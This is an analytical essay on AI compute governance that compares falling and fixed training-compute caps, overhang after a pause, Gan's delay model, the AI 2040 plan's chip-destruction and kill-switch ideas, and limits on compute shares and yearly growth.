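In *AI pause will likely backfire*, the AI researcher Nora Belrose argued that a pause would harm alignment research, give up the lead to China, and create an overhang that led to progress too fast for anyone to study. She expected alignment research to enter a "winter" in which plausible but false ideas became orthodoxy, since researchers would have no new evidence to disprove them. This objection applies more strongly to a falling cap than to a fixed one, because the largest model that researchers could lawfully train would shrink every year. If the cap exempted older models, as MIRI's draft does, researchers could still study the strongest of them.

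In the comments under *AI pause will likely backfire*, a supporter described a pause as a stop-gap that would make stronger international regulation possible. Belrose, who also opposed a global pause, replied that one was highly unlikely and asked whether a stop-gap that led to nothing would be worse than no pause at all. Her question is fair, and it is especially hard to answer for a falling cap in one country. Lifland and colleagues estimate that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies halted. A fixed cap would let American models keep improving in the meantime, but a falling cap designed to hold capability constant would use up the lead almost as fast as a halt.

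One participant partly agreed with Belrose about overhang but expected a smaller and less harmful jump. He doubted that the cost of compute was what limited the largest runs, since nobody had yet spent a billion dollars on one. If companies already had room to train much larger models, a pause would add less to the overhang than she feared. Another participant worried that governments might keep extending a pause because they were afraid to end it, since the longer it lasted, the larger the jump people would expect afterward. A supporter of pausing has since answered that a pause that ends in an explosive catch-up is a failed pause, which is true by definition but doesn't make failure less likely.

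Effective compute would jump more at the end of a falling cap than at the end of a fixed one. Suppose a cap starts at 10^27 and lasts three years, the chips available for training grow 3.3-fold a year, as world AI capacity does now, and efficiency still grows sixfold a year. When a fixed cap ends, the largest possible run grows 36-fold. If the cap instead falls as fast as efficiency grows, effective compute jumps about 7,800-fold when it ends, because developers gain both the growth in chips and three years of better methods. The final level is no higher than it would have been without a cap, but developers would get there in one step.

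How quickly they could take that step depends on the hardware. A run of 3.6 × 10^28 FLOP would take about nine months on Colossus 2, the largest data center of 2026, and eight days on a site 36 times larger. A falling cap would probably also slow research and discourage some investment in chips, so 7,800 is an upper estimate.

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) gives a reason to see spare compute as useful. He models a developer whose compute quadruples each year and who normally spends half of it on capability research. After a one-year delay, the developer could repeat its original path, exactly a year late, with an eighth of its compute, freeing three-eighths for safety research. In his scenario, doing safety research first and then repeating the original path leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe, compared with 75% at full speed.

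Those percentages depend on judgements by the AI Futures Project, the group Lifland and colleagues belong to. As Gan acknowledges, nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides. The result also holds only if developers follow the old, slower path after the delay. A company with rivals would have a strong reason to use all its chips at once, so an agreement needs rules for raising the cap at the end as well as for lowering it.

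Gan's account of danger also complicates the worry about overhang, that capability would rise quickly once a cap ended. He separates the danger of having a model of a given capability in use, which accumulates every month, from the danger of creating a stronger one, which depends on how far capability rises, not how fast. On those definitions, a fast catch-up adds nothing to the second danger and shortens exposure to the first. It does harm by leaving less time to learn how to make each new model safe. Someone who thinks speed is dangerous in itself, because institutions can't adapt, will find Gan's account too reassuring.

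Others would deal with the overhang by controlling the chips. Lifland and colleagues warn that compute left unused under an international agreement could lead to a very rapid rise to superhuman AI if the agreement collapsed. Their group's plan, AI 2040, would let each side destroy chips that the other had built since the deal. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview about the plan, describes two ways to do this. Rivals could hold kill switches for each other's data centers, or they could build new data centers on neutral ground, with American sites in Mongolia and Chinese sites in Canada.

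In the example above, destroying the new chips would remove the 36-fold growth in hardware but leave the 216-fold gain in methods. It would also require the United States and China to trust that nobody would use the switches in an unrelated crisis. Scher and colleagues accept some of this risk to keep existing AI services running. They note that if countries dismantled their chips and chip factories, a country that left the agreement might need a decade or more to rebuild.

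### Costs that grow with each cut

Each cut to the cap affects more organisations. At Grok 4's cost per operation, a cap of 10^27 operations bans only runs that cost more than about $1 billion. If the cap fell sixfold a year, it would ban runs above $28 million after two years and above $5 million after three. By then, many ordinary businesses and research institutes would oppose it, along with the leading AI companies.

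Barnett gives other reasons opposition might grow, although he is writing about restraint in general, not repeated cuts. As AI spreads through the economy, the armed forces and daily life, the drawbacks of holding it back become more obvious. Investors are building data centers on the assumption that progress will continue, and AI companies can lobby harder as they get richer. Barnett uses these trends to argue for acting soon, but they wouldn't stop once a cap was in force, and a yearly cut would give opponents a regular date to organise around.

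Gan's model shows a similar problem with timing. In the scenario with an 8% chance of catastrophe, customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years, but all of it over the first two. A government would have to defend the policy while people felt the losses and before anyone could see the benefits. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, lists economic growth and cures for diseases among the benefits that a slowdown might delay, and says nobody should take such a decision lightly.

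Alexander considered where continued tightening would lead. He wrote that technology will eventually let people train an AI on anything, and that governments will then have to ban all computing, restrict it ever more severely, or accept that AI is going to happen. He joked about limiting people to 1990 MS-DOS machines and then punch cards. He still thought a pause of this kind might buy a few decades.

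In one respect, a falling cap would harm the public less than these arguments suggest. If regulators get the rate right, the best permitted model stays equally capable and gets cheaper to train. People can also keep using older models, which is why Barnett wants any regime to allow inference on them. The public would lose future improvements, and AI companies could calculate that loss more easily than voters could notice it.

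Political support could also increase. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues that political will might change dramatically as AI starts to transform the world, and that there are precedents for very large efforts once it does. Lifland and colleagues think that early limits set a precedent for later ones and give officials practice. A government could also write the cuts into law in advance, so that each would happen unless opponents won a vote to stop it. But support might not last through four or five cuts, and there is no experience with AI limits to go by.

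### Fixed caps, capability tests and growth limits

Some proposals are designed to avoid yearly cuts. The table shows the effective compute of the largest legal run under several limits, assuming that the largest run at the start is 10^27 FLOP, that efficiency grows sixfold a year under every policy, and that unlimited runs would grow fivefold a year.

| Limit | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
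|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cap of 10^24 | 6.0 × 10^24 | 2.2 × 10^26 | 7.8 × 10^27 |
| Cap falling sixfold a year from 10^27 | 10^27 | 10^27 | 10^27 |
| Fixed cap of 10^27 | 6.0 × 10^27 | 2.2 × 10^29 | 7.8 × 10^30 |
| Largest run may double each year | 1.2 × 10^28 | 1.7 × 10^30 | 2.5 × 10^32 |
| No limit | 3.0 × 10^28 | 2.7 × 10^31 | 2.4 × 10^34 |

MIRI's 10^24 is the main published example of a low fixed cap. In the table, runs under this cap stay below the falling cap's level for 3.9 years, which is also how long the falling cap takes to reach 10^24. The low cap therefore gives at least as much protection for that period without a yearly dispute, but it immediately bans runs that the falling cap would allow for years.

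A fixed cap works only if the danger level is far enough above it. MIRI calls its number a gamble that 10^24 FLOP isn't enough to train superintelligence with the methods available before the agreement. It also gambles that 10^22 FLOP won't be enough with methods developed in secret. MIRI can tolerate some improvement under the cap because it hopes the danger level is above the best existing models, though it doesn't know by how much. Once efficiency gains had used up that margin, a regulator would have to start lowering the cap.

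Al Ramiah and colleagues keep a FLOP cap and use capability tests only to adjust it. Lifland and colleagues would instead control how companies divide their compute. In their example, at least 70% would serve outside customers and 25% would go to safety research with published results, leaving 5% for improving capability. The government would measure progress on something like the Epoch Capabilities Index and change the shares if progress was too fast. The publication requirement discourages companies from using the safety share for capability research, because they would pay for the computing and their competitors would get the results.

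This needs auditors inside the companies who can tell what each job is for, and private tests that developers can't prepare for. The usual objection to limits on capability is that nobody can test a model before it exists. This objection is weaker against limits on compute shares, which slow progress without anyone having to predict it. But Lifland and colleagues concede that constant shares would gain most of the extra time at lower levels of capability, when they think extra time is least valuable. They prefer a limit on assessed risk, such as a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per company per month, though they admit it would be harder to run and easier for a government to abuse.

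IFP proposes a conditional limit. Officials would first specify which kinds of automated AI research pose severe risks. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to shift resources to uses such as inference and new applications. The limit would place little burden on companies before they crossed the threshold, but someone would have to notice in time that they had.

**A limit on yearly growth.** OpenAI suggested an early version of this in 2023, when it said developers might limit the growth of training compute. In the table, letting the largest run double each year slows the growth of effective compute by about a quarter on a logarithmic scale, less than a fixed cap of 10^27 does. A limit on all research compute could do more, because it would also restrict the experiments that produce better methods. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025)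 models this for the time horizon, the length of task that an AI system can complete with a given reliability. In the model, growth in the horizon depends on growth in training compute and on improvement in algorithms, which eventually becomes proportional to the growth of compute for experiments.

If training and experiments each keep a constant share of the total, halving the growth rate of research compute halves the growth rate of the horizon. A horizon that doubled every four months would double every eight. With the table's figures, the same rule would cut the growth of effective compute from 30-fold to about 5.5-fold a year, slightly below the sixfold growth under a fixed cap of 10^27. The model describes the long run, so algorithmic progress might take years to slow, and AI systems that do research more efficiently could weaken the link between research compute and progress.

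AI 2040 contains a version of this idea. According to *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast*, governments would limit how fast companies could deploy new compute and robots, auction permits for the scarce capacity, and pay the proceeds to citizens. One participant in an online discussion of the plan preferred to restrict the supply of compute much more heavily and let algorithms improve at the resulting slower pace. He thought this alone would add 15 to 30 years in many cases.

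Limiting the supply of chips requires control over chip production, which Barnett considers much easier than finding chips already sold, because very few factories can make them. Supply limits would also leave fewer idle chips that could cause a jump in training compute if the agreement failed. Their weakness is that they don't remove the existing stock of chips, which is already large enough for training runs of 10^27 FLOP.
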